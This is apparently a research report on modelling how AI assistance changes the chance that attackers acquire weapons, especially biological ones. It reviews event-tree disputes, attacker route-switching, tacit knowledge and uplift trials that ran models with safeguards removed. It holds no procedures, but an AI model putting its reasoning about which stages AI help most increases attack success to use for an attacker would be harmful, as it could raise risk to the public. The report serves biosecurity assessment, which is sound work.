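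The National Academies committee objected that the model treated deliberate choices as random events and that the probabilities of those choices did not depend on how much damage an attack would do. It argued that the attacks of September 2001 had shown that terrorists adapt their means and choose targets where they are likely to succeed. The committee wanted the probability of a choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input", according to a passage DHS (2008) quoted in its technical review of a draft.

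Suppose an attacker has several options. Option i leads to success with probability v_i, and analysts think attackers will choose it with probability q_i. An event tree estimates the probability of success as the average of the v_i, weighted by the q_i, whereas a model of an attacker who knows the options and wants to succeed uses the largest v_i.

The average and maximum chances of success can be close until something changes. Suppose Route A has a 0.2 chance of success and Route B has 0.3, and analysts expect 30 percent of attackers to choose A and 70 percent to choose B. The average is 0.27 and the maximum is 0.30. Now suppose a defender blocks Route B completely.

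| What attackers on Route B do after the block | Overall chance of success | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| All keep trying B | 0.06 | 78% |
| Half switch to A and half give up | 0.13 | 52% |
| All switch to A | 0.20 | 26% |

Route B accounted for 78 percent of the original risk, but blocking it removes only 26 percent of that risk if everyone switches. In that case, an analyst who keeps the original choice probabilities would estimate three times the true benefit.

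DHS replied that it had taken the attackers' intelligence into account by eliciting the probabilities from intelligence analysts, who considered terrorists' objectives and reasoning before giving their judgements. According to the department, committee member Stephen Pollock had argued at a meeting in February 2007 that this was possible. DHS also used a simpler method from decision analysis alongside the event tree, and reported that the results confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities.

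DHS objected in turn to the committee's proposed models, in which attackers choose whatever causes the most damage. It argued that attackers often cannot know which choice that is, since even the government's own sophisticated models do not always predict the consequences correctly. A realistic model would need to use the consequences that attackers expect, and nobody has the data for that. DHS therefore regarded the committee's approach as planning for the worst case.

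Both sides had a point, but about different uses of the model. Intelligence analysts can consider attackers' reasoning when estimating which route they are likely to prefer today. That estimate becomes outdated when a defender blocks the route or a new technology makes another one easier, and the tree has no rule for revising it. DHS could ask its analysts for new estimates after every change, but it would then rely on them to predict how attackers would react, which the committee wanted a model to do. A model in which attackers always find the most damaging option would avoid the outdated estimates, but few real groups would satisfy that assumption.

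Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the committee, developed an alternative along its lines with Smith and Moxley in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2009). In their model, the defender invests first, the attacker observes and chooses, and the defender then responds. Chance still determines what happens after each choice, so the model keeps stage probabilities but does not use them to represent decisions.

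The National Academies committee concluded that the government should not base decisions on the 2006 assessment until it had corrected the deficiencies. Besides the assessment's treatment of attackers' choices, the committee cited mathematical and statistical mistakes and models more detailed than the data could support. DHS accepted only one of the alleged mathematical errors and said that it had not affected the results. It considered the call to discard the assessment unjustified, but publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later versions.

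DHS normalised its 2006 results, dividing each risk by the total and reporting only relative sizes. The department defended this by saying that officials wanted a ranking and that it could easily remove the normalisation. But a ranking cannot show whether the total has changed, which matters for measuring uplift. If AI tripled the risk on every route, the normalised results would look the same as before.

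### What attackers know and analysts do not

Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended event trees in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, co-written with Steve Bennett, who had managed the assessment at DHS. They considered intelligence agencies among the best sources on how attackers behave, but accepted that the agencies' information is incomplete and suggested combining it with other models of attackers' behaviour. They also saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probabilities of attackers' actions and estimating those for natural hazards or engineered systems.

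Gerald Brown, who also worked on the project-network papers and had served on the National Academies committee, replied with Cox using invented examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they are unlikely to work. The attacker therefore chooses the middle one, so knowledge of the ranking makes it wrong. In another, an unsure attacker chooses whatever the experts rank first, so even a random ranking would prove correct.

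A defender can avoid both problems by keeping the ranking secret, but secrecy does not help in a further example, where the attacker investigates the options before choosing. Attack A has a 0.3 chance of success and Attack B has a 0.6 chance, and the attacker can carry out only one of them. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one attack, or to 200,000 for each.

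If the attacker can learn nothing more, B is the obvious choice and the defender should concentrate on it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 0.4 chance that the answer is no, and the attacker then turns to A. Brown and Cox show that splitting the defence would now save more lives, 576,000 compared with 540,000. Extending their arithmetic to other cases gives the following expected deaths:

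| What the attacker can find out first | Defend B heavily | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The probability that the attacker chooses A is 0, 0.4 and 0.3 in the three rows, although the defender has the same information in each. Brown and Cox therefore advise defenders who do not know what attackers can learn to pick the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that option is defending both, which has a worst case of 144,000 expected deaths instead of 342,000.

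They also claim that the risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both attacks, because the attacker will sometimes find that neither would work and do nothing. This minimizes the number of attacks, but not the number of successful ones. The chance of a successful attack is 0.6 if the attacker can investigate neither and 0.72 if the attacker can investigate only B or both.

The OR-gate formula also gives 0.72 for the two attacks (1 − 0.7 × 0.4). An actor who can attempt only one route but knows beforehand which will work is as likely to succeed as an actor who tries them all. In the earlier example of three routes with a 0.1 chance each, perfect advance knowledge would raise a one-route actor's chance from 0.1 to 0.271.

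Brown and Cox's last example combines choice of route with differences in ability. In past data, attacks of type A succeeded 46 percent of the time and attacks of type B only 11 percent, so a defender would naturally protect against A. The attackers know that these totals mix two groups:

| Attackers | Success rate for A | Success rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
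| Weak | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| All | 46% (505 of 1,100) | 11% (110 of 1,011) |

B is easier than A for both groups, but it looks harder in the totals because weak attackers made almost all the attempts at B. If better defences against A pushed everyone toward B, and these success rates held, the overall success rate would rise from 29 to 49 percent. But if strong attackers knew that B was nearly twice as likely to work, they must have had some other reason to choose A 99 percent of the time, and that reason might keep them from switching. Their 91 percent success rate with B is also based on only 11 attacks.

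Ezell objected in a comment that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations his own paper had already identified. Brown and Cox (2011) replied that he had not refuted any of their examples. They also argued that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know "may be worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts do not. The examples prove that this can happen, but because all the numbers are invented, they cannot show how often it does or how large the error usually is.

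### When AI changes the choice of route

An AI system that makes one route easier also gives attackers a reason to switch to it. Most estimates of uplift omit this effect because they change the probabilities of success but hold attackers' choice of route fixed. The size of the effect depends on how closely attackers base that choice on their chances of success.

One way to represent imperfect choice is the logit rule, which economists use for consumers and voters. It gives better options a larger share of the choices, but not all of them:

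share choosing route r = exp(k × p_r) / [sum of exp(k × p) over all routes]

If k is zero, attackers choose at random. When k is large, nearly all of them choose the best route. With k = 10 and the earlier chances of success of 0.2 for Route A and 0.3 for Route B, 27 percent choose A and 73 percent choose B. If AI doubles the chance on Route A to 0.4, the shares reverse and the overall chance of success rises from 0.27 to 0.37, an uplift ratio of 1.37. An analyst who kept the old shares would report 1.20. Using the rule requires a value for k, but there is no large record of attackers' choices from which to estimate one.

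Attackers choose routes based on their beliefs, which may be wrong. An AI system might give fluent and confident advice about Route A without making it any easier. If everyone moved to A as a result, the overall chance of success would fall from 0.27 to 0.20, because those who switched would have given up a better route.

AI could also help people compare routes. Warning an actor who tries only one route away from those bound to fail would bring their chance of success closer to the OR-gate figure. In the three-route example, this kind of help could produce an uplift ratio of at most 2.7, but an experiment that assigned each participant a route would find no uplift.

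The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose AI would raise the chance of success on each of the three routes from 0.1 to 0.3, and the developer stops it from helping with one. For an actor who can try every route, the overall chance of success falls from 0.66 to 0.56. That removes about a quarter of AI's contribution, even though the safeguard covers a third of the routes. The safeguard doesn't affect an actor who can try only one route, because two equally good routes remain.

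These conclusions follow from the arithmetic of choosing among routes and from the general observation that attackers adapt. They do not establish how strongly people who use AI would shift between routes.

### Chokepoints and the cost of switching

Defenders of stage models can reply that some steps have no substitute. If every route passes through the same step, which succeeds with probability c, the chance of success is:

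c × [1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pm)]

Halving c halves the total, however many routes there are, whereas blocking one of the three routes in the example, each at 0.1, reduces the total by only 30 percent. Simply multiplying the stages is therefore right at a real chokepoint, and an analyst can treat the routes as a single stage with its own combined probability.

The 2009 study by Brown and colleagues provides some evidence that chokepoints exist. They analysed a published case with three alternative technologies and found that one task appeared in all three. That task remained a weak point for the planner at every level of effort they gave the opponent, even though the planner could see the delays and switch technologies. Most real planners would be less informed and less adaptable, which makes the finding stronger.

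A step is a chokepoint only relative to a list of routes. If the analyst has missed a route that avoids the step, or a new technology creates one, the step is an obstacle on only some routes. The same is true if the step can be skipped, and Harney and colleagues included the possibility of skipping steps in their estimates. People tend to overlook whatever a list leaves out, so an analyst should be more confident that a step is difficult than that nobody can avoid it.

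Alternative routes also matter less when they are much worse than the main one. If the best route has a 0.3 chance of success and two others have 0.01 each, all three together give 0.314, so leaving out the two weaker routes barely changes the estimate. Mueller made this argument about nuclear terrorism when he judged the other routes to a bomb even less promising than the one he analysed.

Switching can save less time once work has begun. In the project example, a planner who switched at the start could limit a six-month delay to two months. If the delay comes later and none of the work on Task B can be used in the other method, the planner has to start a 12-month task from the beginning. After four months of work on B, switching would save no time, and the project would be delayed by the full six months. Blocking a route late can therefore delay a project more than blocking it early, provided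 the defender notices the project in time.

A group that changes route may also need new skills, equipment or members, and some groups will break up first. Suppose that after each failed route an actor has only a 0.5 chance of being able to start another. With three routes at 0.1, the chance of passing the stage is then:

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5) × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5)^2 × 0.1 = 0.165

This is much closer to the 0.1 for a single route than to the 0.271 for switching without a penalty. But AI could reduce the penalty for switching, for instance by helping a group learn an unfamiliar method more quickly. If AI removed the penalty entirely, the chance of passing the stage would rise from 0.165 to 0.271, an uplift ratio of 1.6, without any route becoming more likely to succeed.

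## Knowledge, teams and budgets that span several stages

A group that switches to an unfamiliar method has to spend time and money learning it, which it then can't spend on other stages. Stages can affect one another even when their order is fixed, because they draw on the same budget, each begins with what the last one produced, and the people who did the earlier work may know things that the later work requires.

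### One budget for several stages

Suppose a project has 10 units of effort, such as months of work, to divide between two stages. If the actor spends e units on a stage with cost c, the chance of passing it is:

p = 1 − exp(−e / c)

Each extra unit spent on a stage raises its chance of success by less than the one before, and spending exactly the stage's cost, c, gives a 63 percent chance. In this invented example, c is 4 for Stage A and 20 for Stage B. The best split of 10 units is about 4 for A and 6 for B, which gives an overall chance of 0.632 × 0.259 = 0.164.

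AI then cuts the cost of Stage A to 1. If the actor still spends 4 units there, the overall chance rises to 0.254. If the actor instead spends 2.3 units on A and the other 7.7 on B, the overall chance rises to 0.288. The chance of passing Stage B rises from 0.26 to 0.32, even though the AI system gives no help with that stage.

| Effect of AI | Overall chance, same split of effort | Overall chance, best new split |
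|---|---|---|
| None | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| Cuts the cost of A from 4 to 1 | 0.254 | 0.288 |
| Makes A free and certain | 0.259 | 0.393 |
| Cuts the cost of B from 20 to 5 | 0.442 | 0.452 |

If the stages were separable, perfect help with Stage A could multiply the overall chance by at most 1/0.632, or 1.58. The uplift ratio in the third row is 2.4 because the actor puts all 10 units into Stage B. The ceiling on uplift at an easy stage therefore holds only if the actor cannot use the freed units at other stages.

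Help with the hard stage still matters more. In the last row, AI cuts the effort Stage B needs by the same factor of four, and the overall chance of success rises much further. Moving effort between stages adds little in this case because the original split was already close to the best one.

The effect of AI also depends on the size of the budget. When AI cuts the cost of Stage A to 1, an actor with 100 units gains about 1 percent, because it was already very likely to succeed. An actor with only 2 units has an uplift ratio of about 3, but its chance of success rises only from 0.011 to 0.032.

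Economists have studied the same mechanism in ordinary work. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply to determine output. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest. They conclude that judging automation one task at a time is incomplete, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating others. The same is true in the example, where cutting the cost of Stage B adds 29 percentage points to the overall chance of success if AI has not helped with Stage A, and 43 points if it has.

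The calculation assumes that effort can move freely between stages and that the actor knows what each stage costs. Money moves easily, but a specialist hired for one stage may be of no use at another. An actor who trusts AI too much may also misjudge the costs. If the actor believes that AI has cut the cost of Stage A to 1 when it is still 4, and moves effort to Stage B, the overall chance of success falls from 0.164 to 0.141.

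### Work that is finished but flawed

Analysts usually record a stage as passed or failed, but people can finish a stage well or badly. The models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* sometimes give two preparatory steps, learning about the target and assembling resources, a 100 percent chance of success. An attacker who fails at these steps never launches an attack, so this failure is counted as fewer attempts per year. The models reflect the quality of the preparation in the probabilities of other steps.

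A step that always succeeds in the model can therefore still affect the result. If AI helps an attacker prepare better, the probability of completing the preparation step cannot rise, because it is already set at 100 percent. The improvement has to appear in experts' estimates for the later steps, so those estimates depend on how well the attacker prepared.

The paper also leaves out steps that make an attack more likely to succeed but aren't essential. It uses one joint probability from experts for all uses of the same tactic within an attack, because an attacker who finds a method that works may be able to reuse it.

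A pass-or-fail record can omit how well an actor completed a stage, even when that affects the next stage. In an invented example, an actor without AI has a 0.3 chance of completing Stage 1 well, a 0.5 chance of completing it badly and a 0.2 chance of failing. The actor's chance of passing Stage 2 is 0.6 if Stage 1 was done well and 0.1 if it was done badly.

| Effect of AI at Stage 1 | Good, bad, failed | Chance of passing Stage 1 | Chance of passing Stage 2, given a pass at Stage 1 | Overall chance |
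|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Turns bad work into good | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Turns failures into bad work | 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, a test that counts passes at Stage 1 would show no uplift, although the overall chance rises by 65 percent. In the third, the same test would show an uplift ratio of 1.25, but the overall chance rises by only 9 percent because the extra passes are of poor quality. An analyst who relies on this test can therefore underestimate AI's effect when it mainly improves work and overestimate it when it mainly helps people reach the minimum standard.

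Stage models can account for the quality of earlier work by estimating each later stage's probabilities separately for good and bad work. The chain rule still applies, but a five-stage model then needs 16 probabilities instead of five, even if only the quality of the most recent stage matters. Few experts have seen enough cases to estimate them all.

### Kremer's O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer built a well-known model of work in which one mistake can ruin the whole product. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the component whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Leaving out capital, expected output is:

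n × B × q1 × q2 × … × qn

Here n is the number of tasks and B is output per worker when everyone works perfectly. Each q is the share of the product's maximum value that one worker is expected to preserve.

Weak work at one task lowers the value of strong work at another. If q1 is 0.9, raising q2 from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.09 to their product. If q1 is 0.3, the same improvement adds only 0.03. But the proportional gain is 20 percent in both cases, so the formula alone does not make stages inseparable. Kremer also assumes that different workers' mistakes are independent.

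The stages become connected when hiring for one depends on how well the others are staffed. In Kremer's model, a firm with excellent staff at every other task gains most from one more excellent worker, so it offers the highest wage, and workers of similar skill end up together. A weapons programme that is strong at most stages would likewise gain most from filling its last gap, whether with a recruit or an AI system. But a covert group can't advertise the job, so this sorting may work poorly.

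Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a single production process, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Under this assumption, a group that lacks a skill cannot make up for it by adding more unskilled members.

In a version of the model where tasks are done in sequence, the best workers go to the later stages, because a mistake there wastes more of the completed work. If a weapons programme assigned its people this way, an analyst who judged the programme by its early work would underestimate it.

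One further difficulty arises when analysts apply the model to weapons. Kremer's q can describe someone who usually works perfectly but sometimes ruins everything, or someone who always does slightly imperfect work. For a firm that cares about average output, they are equivalent. For an actor who needs the result to reach a minimum standard, they are not. The next table uses ten tasks, each with q = 0.95, and Kremer's own three readings of that number:

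| What q = 0.95 means at each task | Expected share of full value | Chance of reaching 80% of full value | Chance of reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect 95% of the time, otherwise worthless | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always preserves 95% of the value | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Perfect half the time, otherwise preserves 90% | 60% | 5% | 83% |

When small flaws accumulate across stages, success can be impossible or certain, depending on how good the result has to be. Multiplying the stages' pass rates gives a 60 percent chance of success in every case.

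### Tacit knowledge and the transfer of work

Quality depends partly on what sociologists call tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and by working with others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley have long argued that assessments of biological weapons give it too little weight. In the 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a programme's success depends on how it organises and manages its work and on the social environment in which people do it. Secrecy makes success harder because it restricts the spread of knowledge within a programme.

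Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026) applies this argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. She disputes the idea that each new technology removes the need for expertise. People have said this about biotechnology since the 1980s, she writes, but past programmes mostly struggled with problems such as building up tacit knowledge, fitting the parts of the work together and adapting methods to local conditions.

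Her main evidence comes from two Soviet weapons that a Russian institute designed and other facilities had to produce. The institute sent samples and extensive written instructions, but staff at the other facilities could not produce the weapons until the designers came to help. At one site in Kazakhstan the work took five years. The visiting team filled the gaps in knowledge, but adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments, and the final weapon differed from the original.

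In a stage model, design would be passed when the institute finished its work, and production would start from that result. The Soviet case suggests that the chance of passing the production stage depended on whether the designers were present. An expert who imagined a capable team receiving complete instructions would have greatly overestimated how quickly it could succeed.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley locates tacit knowledge in individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have personal skills, some of them unconscious, which others learn only by working beside them for a long time. Teams have communal knowledge that no member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team separates. Organisations have habits of working and reasoning that affect results. A stage model that assigns "skill" to a single actor cannot represent the knowledge lost when a team breaks up between stages.

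She also argues that export controls may not stop a covert programme from buying equipment, but can force it to buy from several suppliers, whose products may not work well together. The programme then has to do more research, which exposes other gaps in its knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control leaves the chance of acquiring equipment at 0.9 but lowers the chance of making it work from 0.5 to 0.3. Someone who assessed only the acquisition stage would conclude that the control was useless, although it reduces the overall chance of success by 40 percent.

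The Soviet cases are limited as evidence about AI because they concern production by a large state programme, and a small group might need far less. The Kazakhstan site also eventually succeeded, so missing knowledge delayed it by years but didn't stop it. In a discussion of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) note that the Soviet Union produced large quantities of biological agents despite rigid planning and faked results. In the introduction, Lynn Eden also asks whether the argument will hold for newer tools and how anyone would know.

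### Adding hand-offs to the product

If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, multiplying stage probabilities can make acquisition look too easy because it omits the transfers between stages. Suppose a project has five stages, and each of the four hand-offs between them succeeds with probability h. The overall chance is then:

P(all stages, if each begins with sound work) × h^4

If h is 0.7, leaving out the hand-offs overstates the chance of success about fourfold. If AI helps only within the stages, this does not affect the uplift ratio, because h^4 cancels. If AI also raises h from 0.7 to 0.8, perhaps by helping people document and explain their work, the true ratio is about 70 percent higher than the one calculated without hand-offs.

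An analyst shouldn't add these factors automatically. An expert who estimates the chance of passing Stage 3 "given success at Stage 2" may already be considering the difficulty of taking over someone else's work, and a separate factor would then count it twice. Adding hand-offs also makes the list longer, which risks excessive pessimism just as adding barriers does. It would help to ask experts how likely success is with a sound result from the previous stage, and how likely it is with the result that the actor would probably have. The difference between the two answers is how much the hand-off lowers the chance of success.

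Hand-offs also weaken the case for combining separate tests. If each test starts with correct materials and complete information, the tests together measure the first factor in the formula but provide no evidence about h.

### Brent and McKelvey's challenge

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND in December 2025, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create "a false sense of security". In their June 2025 preprint, they say that assessments wrongly assume biological weapons require tacit knowledge, and that the usual tests overlook how AI could help skilled people as well as novices.

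They offer three kinds of evidence. The first is the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself to make explosives without formal scientific training. The second is a review of past efforts to record laboratory work on viruses in writing. They use both to identify "elements of success" that an AI system could describe in words. Third, they talked with three AI models from 2024 about a test case in virology and judged that the models gave accurate guidance.

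The Norwegian case is relevant to stage models because one person completed the whole sequence. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, stresses that besides following instructions, he had to choose between alternatives, work around practical limits and repeatedly find out what had gone wrong. A lone actor does not have to hand work over to colleagues, so the communal knowledge that matters to a large programme may matter much less. But he needs every skill himself, whereas a team can divide them.

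The case is weaker evidence about biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was more complex than the relevant laboratory techniques, but he worked with explosives, which are not alive. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises that biological agents are sensitive to handling and can fail at intermediate stages, and that the American and Soviet programmes both sometimes had contamination problems they could not overcome. The case is also known because he succeeded, so it shows that a determined amateur can complete a demanding technical project, but not how many would fail.

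He also succeeded without modern AI. If hands-on work is easier for amateurs than assessments assume, the risk is higher with or without AI. The uplift ratio from help with other stages stays the same, and AI has less room to improve the hands-on stage. The historical case therefore supports Brent and McKelvey's claim about false reassurance better than their claim that AI increases the risk. That second claim rests mainly on the conversations.

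Those conversations tested the guidance, not whether anyone could carry it out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices cannot tell good advice from bad, and reports that recent experiments found critical errors in AI-written instructions and troubleshooting. She adds that even correct instructions do not give people the skills to follow them or to adjust for local conditions. Later models may make fewer errors, but their users could still lack those skills. Laboratory trials in which people do the work themselves would test her objection better than conversations do.

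### What counts as tacit

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The RAND paper divides tacit knowledge into separate capabilities, each of which an AI system might be able to explain. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* notes that knowledge is no longer tacit once someone can put it into words. If an AI system explains something that used to require an apprenticeship, Brent and McKelvey can say that the barrier was never really tacit, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley can say that they chose the part of tacit knowledge that is easiest to explain. In her article, she objects to analysts who reduce tacit knowledge to techniques and tips that are easily put into words, although she does not name Brent and McKelvey.

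More of the dispute could be settled by asking how much of the difficulty at each stage comes from tacit knowledge, which nobody can explain. Suppose novices fail at a stage 90 percent of the time, and good explanations would prevent half of those failures. Their chance of success would rise from 10 to 55 percent, even though the remaining failures came from a lack of practice. Tacit knowledge could therefore be a real barrier and AI could still provide a large uplift.

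This argument predates language models. The 2014 paper *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* lists the claim that synthetic biology makes expertise less necessary as one of five "myths", though it explains that the word does not mean the claims are false. By contrast, an article quoted in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* called the field "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". The need for tacit knowledge can change with technology, so evidence from old programmes becomes less reliable as tools improve. But a field's ambition to remove that need is not evidence that it has succeeded.

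Recent opinion remains divided. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, says sufficiently advanced AI may become a source of "otherwise tacit and inaccessible knowledge about implementation". Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, considers AI a possible but still distant concern for weapons development. Most of her essay is about governments using AI to monitor others' programmes, and she warns that AI is of little use for evaluating the tacit side of weapons work because it relies on information people have recorded. An analyst who asks an AI system to estimate stage probabilities could have the same problem.

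Participants in a January 2026 meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that tacit knowledge and differences between local conditions make rigorous evaluation harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees with Brent and McKelvey about the level of risk, but they criticise some of the same practices. She objects to assessments that look at a single stage, and Brent and McKelvey want tests that cover all the main elements of success. Peppin and colleagues were more sceptical about the risk from AI, concluding in 2024 that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with internet access, but they also called for better models of how information leads to harm across the whole chain.

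### When AI works on neighbouring stages

An AI system may also reduce the number of hand-offs. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model firms that can give AI a run of consecutive steps. A firm in the model may do best to include a step that people perform better, because AI can then complete the whole run. The gains depend on whether the steps suited to AI are next to each other, as well as on how many there are. In their data, AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also carries out the neighbouring ones, as the model predicts.

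Their model concerns a firm's costs, but similar reasoning applies to probabilities. Suppose a project has six steps, AI performs three of them, and each transfer between a person and AI succeeds with probability 0.9. If AI performs the first three steps, there is one transfer, which reduces the chance of success by 10 percent. If people and AI alternate, there are five transfers, and the probability that all of them succeed is 0.9^5 = 0.59. A list of the steps that AI can perform would be equally long in both cases.

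A person who uses the same AI system for advice at every stage might also lose less knowledge between stages, provided the system has an accurate record of the earlier work. Errors in that record would carry over too. Physical work still limits this benefit. Laboratory operators and biosecurity experts interviewed for *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* said that much biological work depends on tacit knowledge, such as noticing subtle contamination, and that setting up complex procedures in automated laboratories still takes considerable human effort. The paper adds that AI may reduce this barrier over time. If it does, the chances of success at several stages, and in the transfers between them, could rise together.

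## What uplift experiments show about single stages and whole sequences

Researchers can test whether people who succeed at one stage are more likely to succeed at the next by having the same people attempt both. Most experiments on AI and weapons-related skills were designed to answer the simpler question of whether access to AI helps at all, so they compared people who had AI and the internet with people who had only the internet.

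Some uplift experiments graded written answers about one stage at a time, and others graded a written plan for the whole effort. In two recent ones, novices did practical work in a laboratory, so researchers could count how many people completed a sequence. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing the experiments' estimates of uplift.

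### Written answers about single stages

OpenAI's 2024 test, which supplied the scores that Walsh multiplied, had 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score, on a 10-point scale, by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students.

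Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made, although it notes that a single comparison of total accuracy would have been significant. Researchers who test more stages separately therefore need stronger evidence for each one.

The test also gives little basis for estimating the probability of success at the four stages other than ideation. In principle, only full marks indicate success, and very few participants scored 9 or 10 on any of those four tasks.

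OpenAI allowed for dependence within a stage by giving participants no points for more advanced steps if they missed a preliminary step those steps relied on. No such rule linked one stage to another. But every participant attempted all five tasks, so the scores could show whether people who write good answers about one stage also write good ones about the others. OpenAI's write-up instead compares the groups' averages and numbers of high scores.

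A more recent study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), found much larger gains. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study covered eight sets of computer-based tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of the models.

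### Written plans for the whole effort

A plan covers every stage, so the people writing it can choose a route and decide where to spend their time. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (RAND, 2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked teams of researchers to play attackers and plan an attack. According to the forum summary *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, about 12 teams took part. Eight had an AI model and the internet, and four had only the internet. Each team had up to seven weeks and 80 hours of work per member, and experts then scored its plan for feasibility.

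Teams with one of the two AI models scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams on a 9-point scale, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, though Walsh (2024) points out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences could have been significant in a larger experiment. He adds that no team in either group produced a plan that the experts thought likely to succeed, and that the reasons the plans failed may have differed in important ways. If AI had fixed one fatal flaw in a plan that had three, the plan would still have failed.

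Anthropic has run similar trials with individual participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for the whole acquisition process. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps. In a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic says people using its Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

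Anthropic's later system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, describe a different trial, on virology. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the card for the Mythos Preview model, gives an average score of 0.27 for people without AI and 0.68 for those using the model in its most autonomous setting. The second score is about 2.5 times the first, but these are marks for a written protocol, and their ratio would equal the uplift ratio only if the chance of success rose in proportion to the marks. The two trials also tested different tasks, so a higher ratio in one does not show that the newer model helps more.

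The error counts in the same notes show how far marks and success can diverge. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose that one critical error ruins a protocol and that errors fall at random across protocols. The share with no critical errors would then be about 1.4 percent with Mythos Preview and 0.14 percent with Opus 4.6, a tenfold difference. But the averages don't show how the errors were distributed. If they cluster in the work of weaker participants, both shares could be much higher and the ratio between them much smaller.

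### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how well people could do hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without technical guidance.

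Participants attempted five tasks with materials chosen to be safe: a preparatory task, three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) and a measurement task. They could repeat a task as often as they liked and work on several at once. Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people in the AI group completed all three, compared with five in the internet group.

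| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory task | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Cell task | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| DNA task | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Production task | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measurement task | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the difference on the cell task was significant. The AI group also completed that task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these steps, more people in the AI group than in the internet group completed the step.

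Nine completions are too few to show much about the whole sequence. The ratio of 0.79 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to pass the trial's significance test. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

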